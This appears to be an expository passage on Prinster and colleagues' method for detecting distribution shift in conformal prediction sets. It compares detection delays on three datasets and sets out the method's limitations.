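A second betting test uses only the inputs, so it needs no labels. When its winnings pass a set level, the method starts to estimate weights and adapts the prediction sets. If the main alarm also goes off, the likely cause is a shift in the inputs too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the main alarm goes off, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. This diagnosis is uncertain because inputs and labels can change together.

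In one test on medical-expenditure data, an artificial shift made the cases easier to predict. Unweighted monitoring raised unnecessary alarms, while weighted monitoring raised none, narrowed the intervals and kept coverage at its 90% target.

Prinster and colleagues also changed how the labels depend on the inputs and counted how many cases passed before an alarm. They compared their method with one that tracks the miss rate directly, using the same 1% false-alarm limit for both and averaging over 200 runs.

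| Data | Weighted monitoring | Direct tracking of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

The p-values detect changes faster partly because they use the whole score instead of only whether the set missed. Most of this advantage disappears under a looser criterion that limits the average rate of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. The delays were then 102 and 111 cases on the medical data, and 156 and 154 on the bicycle data.

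The delays are measured in labelled cases, so a hospital that confirms ten diagnoses a week would need almost 12 weeks to collect 116, plus the time each confirmation takes. The limit on false alarms assumes correct weights, so wrong weights may cause an alarm even when the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Prinster and colleagues leave guarantees for approximate weights, and trials in real healthcare settings, to future work.
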